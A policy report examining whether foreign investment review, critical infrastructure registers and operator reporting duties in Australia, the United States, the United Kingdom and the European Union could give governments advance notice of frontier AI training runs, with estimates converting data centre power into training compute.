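# Using infrastructure security laws to gain visibility into frontier AI training runs

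## What could a government learn about a training run before it starts?

Infrastructure security laws give governments powers over facilities whose failure or misuse could harm the country, such as ports, power stations and telecommunications networks. Several governments have recently extended these laws to data centres, which house large numbers of computers. Training the most capable AI models now takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city, so these laws might give a government early notice that someone plans to train such a model.

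Three legal tools could give a government that notice. Foreign investment review is a government's power to examine, block or set conditions on investments by foreign persons. An asset register is a government list of critical facilities with details of their ownership, control and operation. An operator reporting duty legally requires whoever runs a facility or service to give the government specified information. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (the SOCI Act) includes a register and reporting duties. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have a different mix of these tools, with different thresholds.

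### Training runs and their size

A training run is the continuous computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. Computers pass huge quantities of data through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. Using the finished model to answer users' questions is a separate process called inference. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A developer needs a cluster to train one, which is a set of many AI chips networked to work on one computation.

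The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), and a run of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the size of a run of 10^25 FLOP. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or cluster. A compute threshold, the level above which a legal duty applies, can be an amount of training compute or a computing speed.

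The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing. Grok 4 is a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest run as of late 2026 is probably bigger than Grok 4's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and developers often disclose too little for outsiders to work out a figure directly. In the forum discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, one commenter put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 10^27 FLOP, but that is a guess based on the hardware Anthropic probably had, not on any disclosure.

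### Why release is a late signal

Mythos Preview is also the best recent example of why a government might want to know about a run early. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that signs of unusual ability appeared during training, and that the company held a 24-hour internal review before it opened an early version to its own staff on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic announced the model publicly on 7 April, six weeks after the internal release. It gave access only to selected partners for defensive security work, so a law triggered by general release would not have covered the model.

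Earlier notice would give officials time to ask the developer about testing, check how well the site protects the weights from theft, and prepare the people who defend important networks. Anthropic brought in outside testers, including government organisations, but other developers may not. *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*, a December 2025 submission from the Australian AI policy charity Good Ancestors, describes a hypothetical attack that relies on the existing market for rented chips. A foreign actor rents chips in a Sydney data centre, trains a model for cyberattacks and uses it against Australian financial institutions, while the operator struggles to identify which customer is responsible.

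### The stages from empty land to a released model

The table lists information about a large new site in the order in which that information is created. The lead times are approximate and are measured back from the first day the site could train a model. They are based mostly on American projects, where the evidence is best.

| Stage | Who holds the information | Lead time before training can start | Tool that could apply |
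|---|---|---|---|
| Site and finance | Site developer, investors, lenders | About two years for a gigawatt site | Foreign investment review, if the investor is foreign |
| Planning consent | Local planning and environmental authorities | Six months to two years | None directly, though the files can support a review |
| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator | Similar to planning, if the site needs the grid at the outset | Operator reporting duty, if it binds the grid company |
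| Chip purchase | Chip maker, server maker, buyer | About three months from sale, longer from order | Foreign investment review, if approval carries a duty to report changes |
| Commissioning | Site operator and the owner of the computers | Up to five months | Asset register, operator reporting duty |
| Start of training | AI developer, possibly its cloud provider | None | Operator reporting duty |
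| Release | The public | Months after the start | None in time |

The investment in a data centre comes before the training run, and it is large. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database uses a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. When a foreign company builds a new facility rather than buying an existing business, it makes a greenfield investment. A review of that investment could give officials information about the investor and the project before anyone clears the land. The review need not cover the chips, since a different company may buy those later, and a purely domestic project would not be reviewed.

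Planning consent produces the most records, and many of them are public. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the main supply fails. Because these generators pollute, a builder in the United States normally needs an air quality permit that lists their number and capacity. Epoch AI combines such permits with satellite images, in which rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. It estimates that its database, built mostly from public sources, covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. A government can therefore learn of many large sites without any security law. But permits don't always predict what will be built, because builders change their plans, as Microsoft did when it paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Some local authorities also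 publish nothing online.

A grid connection request should be a strong signal, because few other customers ask for hundreds of megawatts, but developers in a hurry can avoid relying on the grid. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, only one of the three data centres at xAI's Colossus complex on the Tennessee–Mississippi border draws firm power from the grid, and the other two run on a gas plant that xAI built for itself. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* adds that xAI put the power equipment across the state line from the computers, under a temporary approval from Mississippi regulators, and built in six months what took a rival project 15. An official who monitored only Tennessee's grid queue would have missed much of one of the world's largest AI sites.

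Chips arrive late in the sequence. Epoch AI assumes about three months between the sale of a chip and its first use. It allows 150 days between the completion of a building's roof and first operation, the time it typically takes to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. This is the natural time for an entry in an asset register, because the asset now exists and has an operator who can describe it.

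The start of training, by contrast, may not change anything visible from outside. The developer will have known about the run for months, because a large run follows a long series of smaller experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an interview in which Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained that a developer wants to be sure its method works before it commits a large amount of computing to it. Outside the company, the party best placed to notice a run is the cloud provider, a company that owns computers and rents their use to customers remotely. Some proposals would place a know-your-customer duty on cloud providers, requiring them to verify who their customers are and, in some versions, to report certain uses.

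Some time still passes between the start of a run and the release of the model. Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030 assumed runs of two to nine months. Run length has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but Epoch AI calculates that a developer planning a run longer than about nine months would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. According to *GPT 6*, an unofficial tracking page, OpenAI began training GPT-6 Astra in about January 2026 and released it on 3 September. A report on the first day of that run would have reached the government about eight months before the release.

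A large limitation of the table is that it describes only the first run at a new site. For later runs, the finance, permits and chips are already in place, and the developer can start on computers that were doing other work the day before. The early stages give up to two years' notice of the capacity to train, but no notice of these later runs.

### Four facts that are easy to confuse

A government has four separate things to find out: that a large data centre exists, who controls it, who is using it, and what they are computing. It can know any one of these without knowing the next. Much of the debate about visibility goes wrong because people treat knowledge of a data centre as knowledge of the work inside it.

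At the Colossus sites, it is easier to establish that the facilities exist and who owns them than who uses them and for what. Anyone with satellite images can confirm that they exist, and SpaceXAI's ownership is public. But Epoch AI lists the user of Colossus 1 as Anthropic, a competitor. Willison (2026) quotes a securities filing in which SpaceX, the parent company, says it is training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while renting capacity across both sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Either side can end that arrangement on 90 days' notice, so an accurate record of who uses the sites could be wrong three months later. It is also unclear from the quoted passage whether Anthropic uses its share for training, experiments or answering customers.

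Frontier AI developers commonly use hardware that other companies own. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Which developer rents which site is often secret. Colocation adds another layer of separation, because the data centre company rents out space, power and cooling to customers who install their own computers. The operator on a government's register may therefore not own any of the chips in the building.

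The three legal tools cover some of the four facts better than others. Foreign investment review and asset registers cover whether a facility exists and who controls it, because lawmakers designed them to find out who could interfere with a facility. An operator reporting duty can reveal who the user is, if the operator knows. What the user is computing is the hardest fact to learn, and the only one that would tell a government about a training run. In December 2025, OpenAI and the Australian company NEXTDC announced a planned 550 MW campus in Sydney, years before it could be finished. A government can learn from the announcement that a facility is coming and who the main parties are, but not when, or whether, a frontier run will take place there.

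### From megawatts to training compute

Since power is the thing that permits, grid companies and registers are most likely to record, it helps to know how much training a given amount of it can support. The relevant figure is the rated IT load: the electrical power, in megawatts (MW), that a data centre is designed to supply to its computing equipment. Cooling and lighting come on top. The conversion is a single multiplication:

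training compute = (IT load ÷ IT load per chip) × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves in practice, and 40% is a common assumption. NVIDIA's H100, the industry's yardstick, accounts for 1.4 kilowatts (kW) of IT load per chip and has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. One megawatt (MW) therefore supports about 714 chips. At 40% utilisation, they perform 2.9 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP over a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period needs about 4 MW, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 40 MW.

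Both chip figures are consistent with published sources. NVIDIA gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, or 1.28 kW per chip, and adding Epoch AI's 14% allowance for other computing equipment brings that to 1.45 kW. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second for 16-bit numbers, but according to a footnote, that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed and that frontier developers are not thought to use in training. Without sparsity, the speed is 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second.

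The 16-bit assumption is less certain. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit ones. Newer chips widen the difference. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 chips of its current Vera Rubin generation in a 100 MW facility, with a combined peak of 7 × 10^20 operations a second at 8 bits and 1.6 × 10^20 at 16 bits. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts the previous generation, the GB300, at 2.12 kW per chip, including a share of the cooling. The table repeats the calculation for all three chip generations, assuming 40% utilisation and 100 days of training, and treats the quoted power for the newer chips as IT load.

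| Chip and number format | FLOP from 1 MW in 100 days | MW needed for 10^25 FLOP | MW needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4 | 40 |
| H100, 8-bit | 4.9 × 10^24 | 2 | 20 |
| GB300, 16-bit | 4.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 | 25 |
| GB300, 8-bit | 8.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Vera Rubin, 16-bit | 5.5 × 10^24 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit | 2.4 × 10^25 | 0.4 | 4 |

The Rubin figures are based on the manufacturer's peak speeds, and real runs may reach less than 40% of them. Even at 20%, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 8 MW. A megawatt threshold based on 16-bit training on H100s would therefore be up to ten times too high for the chips now reaching the market. A developer could also halve the power needed by training for 200 days instead of 100.

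### Why power is a poor guide to a single run

The largest sites far exceed these numbers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic has about 1,037 MW of IT power, Colossus 2 has 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. About one in five of Epoch AI's estimates is likely to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW by 2028.

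Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity of any known site, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. On the assumptions above, with 8-bit numbers, the whole site could perform about 10^26 FLOP in a day and match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in five days. A developer using about 1% of the site could reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A government metering the site's total power use could not distinguish that 1% from ordinary variation in demand.

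Other work fills most of the rest. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and research and development, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A bigger budget also doesn't imply a bigger run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, even as its projected annual spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Anyone who relied on the growth of OpenAI's data centres that year to predict its next final run would have wrongly expected a larger one.

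An official could also underestimate the size of a run, because a single run can be spread across several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters and that Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Exact power readings for one of those clusters would have covered only part of the run, and an official could not have told from them that the other parts existed.

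## How much does foreign investment review reveal, and how early?

In Australia, some foreign investors must file for review before they sign a lease on a data centre. A filing identifies the people behind the project but usually contains little about what the computers will do. Purely domestic projects require no such filing, which matters most in the United States, where most of the largest AI sites are.

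### How a review works

A review starts when an investor plans something that the law makes notifiable, such as buying a stake in a port operator. Some filings are mandatory, and investors make others voluntarily because a government that has cleared a deal normally gives up its power to reopen it. The investor describes itself, its target and the deal. Officials consult the security agencies, and a minister or committee then clears the investment, blocks it, or clears it on conditions. These conditions are binding requirements on how the investor behaves, such as where the company stores its data or who may sit on its board. Officials monitor compliance and can seek penalties for breaches.

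In Australia, the Treasurer decides under the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975, the Foreign Investment Review Board (FIRB) advises, and Treasury officials do the daily work. According to the Australian Treasury's *Australia's Foreign Investment Policy* (2026), the Treasurer has 30 days once the investor has paid the fee, and can add up to 90 days by writing to the investor and another 90 by publishing an interim order, for a total of 210 days, or longer if the investor agrees. The law presumes that investments should proceed, and the Treasurer approves the overwhelming majority, so for a government that wants to know about training runs, the main value of the process is the information it collects.

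### Australia: filing before the first contract

A foreign company that starts an ordinary business in Australia generally doesn't have to notify anyone. But a foreign person must give notice before starting a "national security business", whatever it is worth. Under the Australian Treasury's *Guidance Note 7* (2026), making plans and gathering information don't count as starting a business, but steps such as taking out a business lease, hiring employees, signing business contracts and applying for licences do. A foreign company whose planned data centre meets the national security test should therefore file before it takes any of those steps, at the very beginning of the site and finance stage.

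Acquiring land is a second trigger. Foreign investors generally need approval to acquire vacant commercial land at any price, and a lease likely to run for more than five years counts as an interest in land. A third trigger applies to foreign government investors, who need approval to start any new Australian business, sensitive or not, so a sovereign wealth fund that set up its own data centre company would have to file.

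A foreign buyer of an existing company needs approval for a stake of 10% or more if the company is a national security business, whatever its size. For other companies, Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* gives the usual threshold as a 20% stake in an entity worth A$347 million or more. A company worth that much might own a data centre of very roughly 20 MW, excluding chips, based on Epoch AI's figure of US$12 million per megawatt for land, buildings and utilities. Investors from the United States and other countries with trade agreements have a much higher threshold in sectors that Australia does not consider sensitive.

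### The borrowed definition

Whether a data centre is a national security business depends largely on a separate law, the SOCI Act. According to the Australian Treasury's *Guidance Note 8* (2023), the category includes any business that is the responsible entity for an asset under the Act, or that holds a direct interest in a critical infrastructure asset as the Act defines it. A business can also qualify in other ways, such as by holding classified information, but these concern defence, intelligence and telecommunications.

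The guidance applies this test to data centres according to whose data they hold. A foreign person must notify before starting a data centre or cloud business that stores or can access classified information, or that stores or processes business critical data for an Australian government or an entity responsible for critical infrastructure. A data centre whose only customer is an AI developer may fall outside both categories. Because Treasury uses the SOCI Act's wording, any gap in the Act's definition, which the next section covers, also affects investment review.

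Suppose two foreign companies each plan a 100 MW data centre in Sydney. The first will host records for a state government and must notify before it starts. The second will lease the whole building to an AI developer for training. With GB300 chips and 8-bit numbers, at 40% utilisation, the second data centre could perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which is more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The national security test may not require the second company to notify, in which case it would have to do so only because of the land or because a foreign government is among its investors.

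The guidance partly addresses this by encouraging foreign persons who acquire land for a data centre to file voluntarily if no mandatory rule applies to them. The Treasurer can call in an investment that nobody notified for up to ten years after it happened, and a voluntary filing ends that risk. Investors putting billions of dollars into a building will usually want that certainty, as will their lenders. *AI data centres in Australia*, an article by the Australian law firm Mallesons, treats approval to start a data centre as a normal step in a project. In practice, the gap may therefore let few large, reputable projects through, but voluntary filing is least likely to reveal investors who want to avoid attention.

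Growth is harder to detect. Treasury's guidance gives the example of a foreign-owned gas storage company that doubles its capacity and passes the size threshold for a national security business. The company need not file, because expansion does not change the nature of what it does. Only the next foreign investor to buy into it must notify. By the same reasoning, a foreign-owned data centre could probably grow from 20 MW to 200 MW without a new filing, if it needed no more land. It is less clear whether a switch from web hosting to AI training would require one. Treasury considers whether a new activity needs new licences or differently skilled staff, and whether it results in a materially different service. An operator that rents out space and power could argue that its service stays the same whatever its customers compute.

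Colla, Galloway and Smith (2026) suggest in *Navigating FIRB rules for national security businesses* that the government might set or adjust the threshold at which data centres count as critical infrastructure for investment review, as part of its wider work on data centre policy. A threshold in megawatts would cover the second Sydney building. It would need to be low to give useful visibility into training runs, because newer chips can do more computation with each megawatt.

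### What an application contains about intended use

Colla and colleagues list the main points that an application for a stake in a national security business should cover: how much control the investor will have, what changes it plans, what sensitive information the business holds and how that information will be protected, and what risks the deal creates for national security. An applicant could answer all of these fully without mentioning chips, training compute or AI developers. Officials can ask further questions during the review, but they could get such details only in cases where they thought to ask.

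Even a candid applicant may not know the answers. Mallesons notes that the main customers underwriting a project may be unclear when the tenant is a "neocloud", a company that rents data centre space and sells access to AI computers inside it. The firm asks for one-on-one briefings between FIRB and investors about customers, which suggests that investors already expect the outcome to depend partly on who the customers are. Earlier filings can also include less information. Two years before a site opens, the investor may have no tenant, and the chips it will use may not yet be on sale.

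When an approval expires, officials have another chance to ask about the project. According to Mallesons, a company with approval to start a data centre generally has 12 months to begin operations, which the Treasurer can extend to 24. Large sites take longer than that, so investors have to seek variations or file again. They dislike the extra work, and the government has agreed to make 24 months the default. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that some approvals were already being given for that long. The change is reasonable for investors, but officials lose a chance to learn that a project has found a tenant or doubled in size. A condition requiring investors to report such changes would provide the same information with less work than a second application.

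The Australian Treasury has also brought the government's data centre expectations into the review. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), published in March, sets out how developers can align their projects with the national interest. Investors should, for example, pay their share of grid costs, bring new clean energy and use little water. Since May, Treasury's policy has been to prioritise data centre proposals that meet the expectations, where possible. Reviews can take up to 210 days, so investors have a clear interest in being prioritised.

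This lets the government ask about training without a new Act. It could add an expectation that applicants state how much computing capacity they plan, whether they intend it for training and who the main customers are, and update the statement when the facts change. However, an expectation only influences the order in which officials handle applications, so an investor could leave the statement out and accept a slower review. The expectation would also create no continuing duty unless the Treasurer made it a condition.

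The government is now considering firmer rules. *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, proposes requirements for large data centres and conditions for AI training. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reports that the proposals would cover commercial data centres of 30 MW or more and companies that train AI at large scale in Australia. Unlike investment review, these rules would apply even without a foreign owner.

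### The 2026–27 Budget reforms

In May 2026, the Australian government announced a larger overhaul of investment review, described in the Australian Treasury's *Further streamlining and strengthening the foreign investment framework* (2026). Most of the changes need legislation, and Treasury promised to consult on a draft before it went to Parliament. None of the reforms mentions training runs, but five could affect what the government learns about training runs.

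- **New notification rules.** The Treasurer would get a tool to adjust mandatory notification in sensitive sectors more quickly. Treasury had not yet defined the sectors. Colla and colleagues think that AI investments might be among those covered.
- **Wider conditions.** The Treasurer could require an investor to do something, or refrain from it, before, during or after the investment.
- **Undertakings from third parties.** The Treasurer could accept legally binding promises from people other than the applicant.
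- **Control without ownership.** In limited circumstances, the Treasurer could call in commercial arrangements that might give a foreign party control, such as loans and offtake agreements, in which a customer commits in advance to buy a producer's output.
- **Information sharing.** Officials could share protected information from applications more freely for regulatory purposes.

The third-party undertakings look most useful for finding out about training. A data centre owner may be unable to promise to report training runs because it can't see them, but the AI developer that rents the building can, and it could give the undertaking directly. Treasury presents undertakings as a way to reduce risks it has identified in a particular deal, so officials would first have to show that unreported training was such a risk.

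The provision on control without ownership might apply to a foreign developer that rents most of an Australian-owned cluster, since a contract for a cluster's whole capacity resembles an offtake agreement. This reading is speculative. Treasury says the power would be used rarely and would not affect ordinary business, which for every large AI developer includes renting computers.

### The United States: buying a business, not building one

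The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is made up of several departments and chaired by the Treasury. It can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 also lets it review some smaller stakes in sensitive businesses, if they bring a board seat, access to important technical information or a say in decisions. The parties can file a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, which may be followed by a 45-day investigation and then 15 days for the President to decide.

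Most filings are voluntary, but investors must file for certain stakes in companies that deal in critical technologies, and when a foreign government takes a substantial interest in certain sensitive businesses. Neither rule fits data centres well. The technology category covers businesses that design, make or develop export-controlled technology, so a company that only buys and runs advanced chips does not qualify on that ground. The infrastructure list for smaller stakes includes data centres only if they are located with a submarine cable landing station. An ordinary AI data centre can come under review when a foreign buyer takes control of its owner, or when the business holds certain kinds of sensitive personal data.

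New construction mostly falls outside CFIUS's powers. Its regulations give the example of a foreign company that arranges finance, builds a plant, buys supplies, hires staff and purchases the technology it needs. The company has not acquired a US business, so CFIUS has no deal to review. The same would be true of a foreign company that built a data centre and bought 50,000 chips for it.

The main exception is real estate. CFIUS can review a foreign person's purchase or lease of land near listed military sites and certain ports and airports, even if the land is empty. The zone extends one mile from most listed bases and up to 100 miles from some. Filing is voluntary. In 2022, CFIUS concluded that it had no jurisdiction over a corn mill that the Chinese company Fufeng planned about 12 miles from Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, because the base was not on the list. The Treasury added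 the base the following year. A government could not rely on this rule for notice of foreign AI data centres, because its reach depends on the distance to the nearest base.

President Trump's *America First Investment Policy* memorandum of February 2025 called for stronger CFIUS authority over greenfield investments, particularly to restrict foreign adversaries' access to American talent and operations in AI. The memorandum did not itself extend the committee's jurisdiction; the administration planned to work with Congress on that. Because the proposal focused on adversaries, a Canadian or Japanese company building a data centre in Ohio might still have nothing to file even if Congress adopted it.

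A full CFIUS notice contains a good deal of information about the buyer's intentions. The parties must describe the business's products and government contracts, the buyer's owners, and any plans to close facilities, move them abroad, sell technology or stop supplying American customers. They do not have to say what an AI cluster will compute. The requirements reflect an old worry that a foreign owner might take something important away from the country.

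### The United Kingdom: any buyer, but few new builds

The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones. If a company works in one of the sensitive sectors that ministers have specified, a buyer must notify the government before its holding of the company's shares or votes passes 25%, 50% or 75%. The Act took effect in January 2022 with 17 such sectors, including AI and data infrastructure. Officials have 30 working days to decide whether to call the deal in for a full assessment, which takes up to another 30 working days and can be extended by 45.

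Both sector definitions were originally narrow. The data infrastructure sector mainly covered facilities that serve specified public authorities or connect telecommunications networks. The AI sector covered companies that develop AI for advanced robotics, for cyber security, or to identify or track people, objects or events. It was arguably unclear whether this included a company developing a general-purpose model, although current models' ability to find software flaws makes the cyber security purpose harder to rule out.

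In July 2025, the UK government began consulting on changes to the sectors. It proposed adding data centres that companies run for third parties, which would cover the colocation companies that house much AI hardware. Coverage would no longer depend on having a public sector customer. Ministers can change the sectors through regulations, so the UK can fix a poor definition more easily than a country that has to amend its main statute.

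None of this requires a filing for a new data centre, because a company that sets up a subsidiary and builds one has not acquired an existing business in a sensitive sector. Ministers can call in the acquisition of land or other assets, and a lease can qualify because the Act's definition includes acquiring a right to use them. But ministers must first learn of the acquisition, most likely from a voluntary notification, a planning application or the press.

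### The European Union: national decisions, a common minimum

In the European Union, member states decide whether to allow an investment. Under Regulation 2019/452, a government that screens an investment shares information about it with the European Commission and the other member states, which can comment. The regulation names data processing and storage among the kinds of infrastructure to consider, and AI among the technologies. The required information includes the investor's ownership, the source of its funds, the value of the deal, and the products and operations of both companies, but not planned training compute.

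The Council and the European Parliament agreed on a replacement regulation in December 2025. It will require every member state to have a screening system that covers at least a common set of sensitive areas, including AI, semiconductors and some digital infrastructure. Its rules apply only after an 18-month transition, so the 2019 regulation still governs cooperation in late 2026.

The new regulation will also cover investments that foreign companies make through European subsidiaries. In *Xella* (2023), a case about a Hungarian gravel quarry, the Court of Justice held that the 2019 regulation did not generally cover an investment by an EU company merely because the company's ultimate owner was outside the Union. Data centre companies often invest through subsidiaries in Ireland, Luxembourg or the Netherlands, so the change could open many more American-owned projects to review.

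National rules on new buildings vary. Most systems deal with acquisitions, but Denmark also requires authorisation for some new companies that foreign investors set up in sensitive sectors. Germany reviews stakes in operators of critical infrastructure, which it defines using its cybersecurity rules, much as Australia uses the SOCI Act. But since 2022 the German rules have counted a colocation data centre as critical once its contracted IT load reaches 3.5 MW, whoever its customers are. On the assumptions used above for the Sydney building, 3.5 MW could support nearly 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The problem therefore comes from using a definition that depends on whose data a facility holds, rather than from borrowing a definition.

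### The four regimes compared

| | Australia | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main mandatory triggers | Starting a national security business or buying 10% of one; vacant commercial land; most foreign government investments | Certain stakes in critical technology companies; certain foreign government stakes | Passing 25%, 50% or 75% of a company in a sensitive sector | Set by each member state |
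| New data centres | Yes, if the business meets the national security test or the land needs approval | No, except through land near listed sites | No mandatory filing; ministers can call in land and asset deals | Usually no; Denmark covers some |
| Leases | Yes, if likely to exceed five years and above any value threshold | Reviewable near listed sites | Can be called in | Varies |
| What brings a data centre in | Mainly government or critical infrastructure data | Mainly foreign control of an existing business | Sector definition, originally tied to public sector customers and networks | Varies; a power threshold in Germany |
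| Planned AI training in the filing | No standard question | No standard question | No standard question | Not in the EU's required information |
| Continuing reports as a condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under national law |
| Domestic investors | Not covered | Not covered | Covered when they buy, not when they build | Not covered by the regulation |

Australia has the earliest and widest trigger for new sites. The United States has the narrowest, which is unfortunate because most of the sites are there. But Australia is more likely to host American developers than to produce its own frontier developer, and it treats American companies as foreign persons. Review can therefore give Australian officials some information about companies that CFIUS never sees as investors in the United States.

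### Conditions as a source of continuing reports

A filing describes an investor's plans as they stand when it is submitted. To learn about a training run that starts three years later, a government needs a reporting duty that continues after approval, which it can most naturally impose as a condition of that approval. Section 74 of the Australian Act already allows the Treasurer to impose conditions. FIRB's *Protecting the National Interest* (2020) sets out the principles for doing so, which include balancing protection of the national interest against the burden on the investor.

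A useful condition would name an event that the investor can recognise. It might require 60 days' notice before any customer takes more than 10 MW of IT load, along with the customer's name and whether it plans to train models. This is easier to enforce than a duty to report every run above 10^26 FLOP, because the landlord signs the contract for power. Officials would know whom to ask about training runs, although the notice would not tell them when a run started. The customer could then give an undertaking that covers the runs themselves.

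Most of the conditions Australia places on foreign investment are confidential, so it is hard to know whether Treasury has tried requiring anything like reports about training. The published cases in other countries involve ownership, location and access, and none includes such a requirement.

The case closest to a data centre involved MineOne, a Chinese-controlled company that bought land in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in June 2022 and installed computers for mining cryptocurrency. The land was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which operates nuclear missiles. MineOne did not notify CFIUS, which learned of the purchase from a public tip. In May 2024, President Biden ordered the company to remove its equipment within 90 days and sell the land within 120. The order referred to specialised foreign-made equipment that might be capable of surveillance. The government had the power to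 act, but the order came almost two years after the purchase, long enough for a developer to complete several training runs.

In a second case, the American AI chip maker Cerebras planned to sell shares to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that was also its largest customer. The companies notified CFIUS in 2024 and changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that it had obtained clearance. The notice concerned the share sale. G42 was also paying for AI supercomputers that Cerebras had installed in the United States, but buying or renting computers is not an investment in a US business. For someone interested in training runs, the customer relationship would have mattered more than the shares.

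The United Kingdom's telecommunications sector provides a better example of a continuing condition. When the Emirati company e&, which held about 15% of Vodafone, deepened its relationship with the company, the British government required Vodafone to set up a national security committee to oversee sensitive work. The government published a summary of that order in January 2024, as the 2021 Act requires. A similar committee inside a data centre company could review large customer contracts and report on them, though the government would need a national security reason to require one.

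The political direction is mixed. Clayton Utz's *Australia's 2026–27 Budget and the foreign investment landscape* tells foreign investors to expect intensive engagement on data centres, especially those involving AI infrastructure, and more active monitoring, including site visits. But Treasury is also reviewing old conditions, beginning with those on tax, and may remove any whose reporting burden far outweighs its value. Talwani (2026), in *Treasury consults on foreign investment framework reforms*, reported the opening of a consultation on existing conditions in August. The American memorandum of 2025 goes further, saying that agreements with investors should generally consist of concrete actions with an end date rather than perpetual compliance duties. A duty to report training runs for as long as a data centre operates is the kind of open-ended obligation both governments say they want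 to reduce. Officials could make it more acceptable by limiting it to rare events, such as a new customer above a high threshold.

Conditions also cover data centres unevenly. The Treasurer imposes them deal by deal, so one of two identical data centres might have to report while the other might not. If the foreign owner later sells to an Australian pension fund, the new owner may have no duty to report, even though the same developer is training on the same chips.

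Investors' reports must also reach officials who understand them. Treasury can already consult other Australian agencies about a proposal, but strict secrecy rules protect the information investors provide. Officials who assess AI risks might therefore not see a report that a foreign-owned site had taken on a frontier AI developer as a customer. The planned reform of information sharing could help if the legislation includes AI security among the purposes for which information can be shared.

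### The owners that review does not see

The case for using investment review is weakest where the owner is domestic. American companies lead the New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene sites. Amazon did not have to ask CFIUS before building New Carlisle, nor did SpaceXAI before building Colossus 2.

Foreign investment in an American AI project does not necessarily reveal the developer's training plans to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The Japanese group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, for example, were among the initial investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. CFIUS can review a foreign investment if the investor gains control of a US business or certain rights in a sensitive one, but a passive investor or a lender may gain neither. Even if CFIUS did review the investment, it would focus on what the investor could influence or learn, and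 would consider the developer's training plans only if they affected that.

Australia has a smaller version of the same gap. Its law treats a company as a foreign person if one foreign investor holds at least 20% of it, or if several together hold at least 40%, so some companies that Australians think of as local have to file. But NEXTDC would need approval for its planned Sydney campus with OpenAI only if its shareholders made it a foreign person. OpenAI is foreign, but it might be involved only as a customer, and whether it had to file would depend on whether its contract gave it an interest in land. A long lease of a building would do so, but a contract to use computers that someone else owns and operates probably would not, even though either could support the same training run.

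Britain's review covers domestic buyers, which shows that a government can drop the nationality test. But a law that still requires an acquisition would not cover a domestic company building a data centre on its own land. To cover that company, a government would have to make construction or operation the trigger. The law would then be a licensing or registration scheme for data centres rather than investment review in the ordinary sense.

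## Does Australia's critical infrastructure register cover data centres that train AI?

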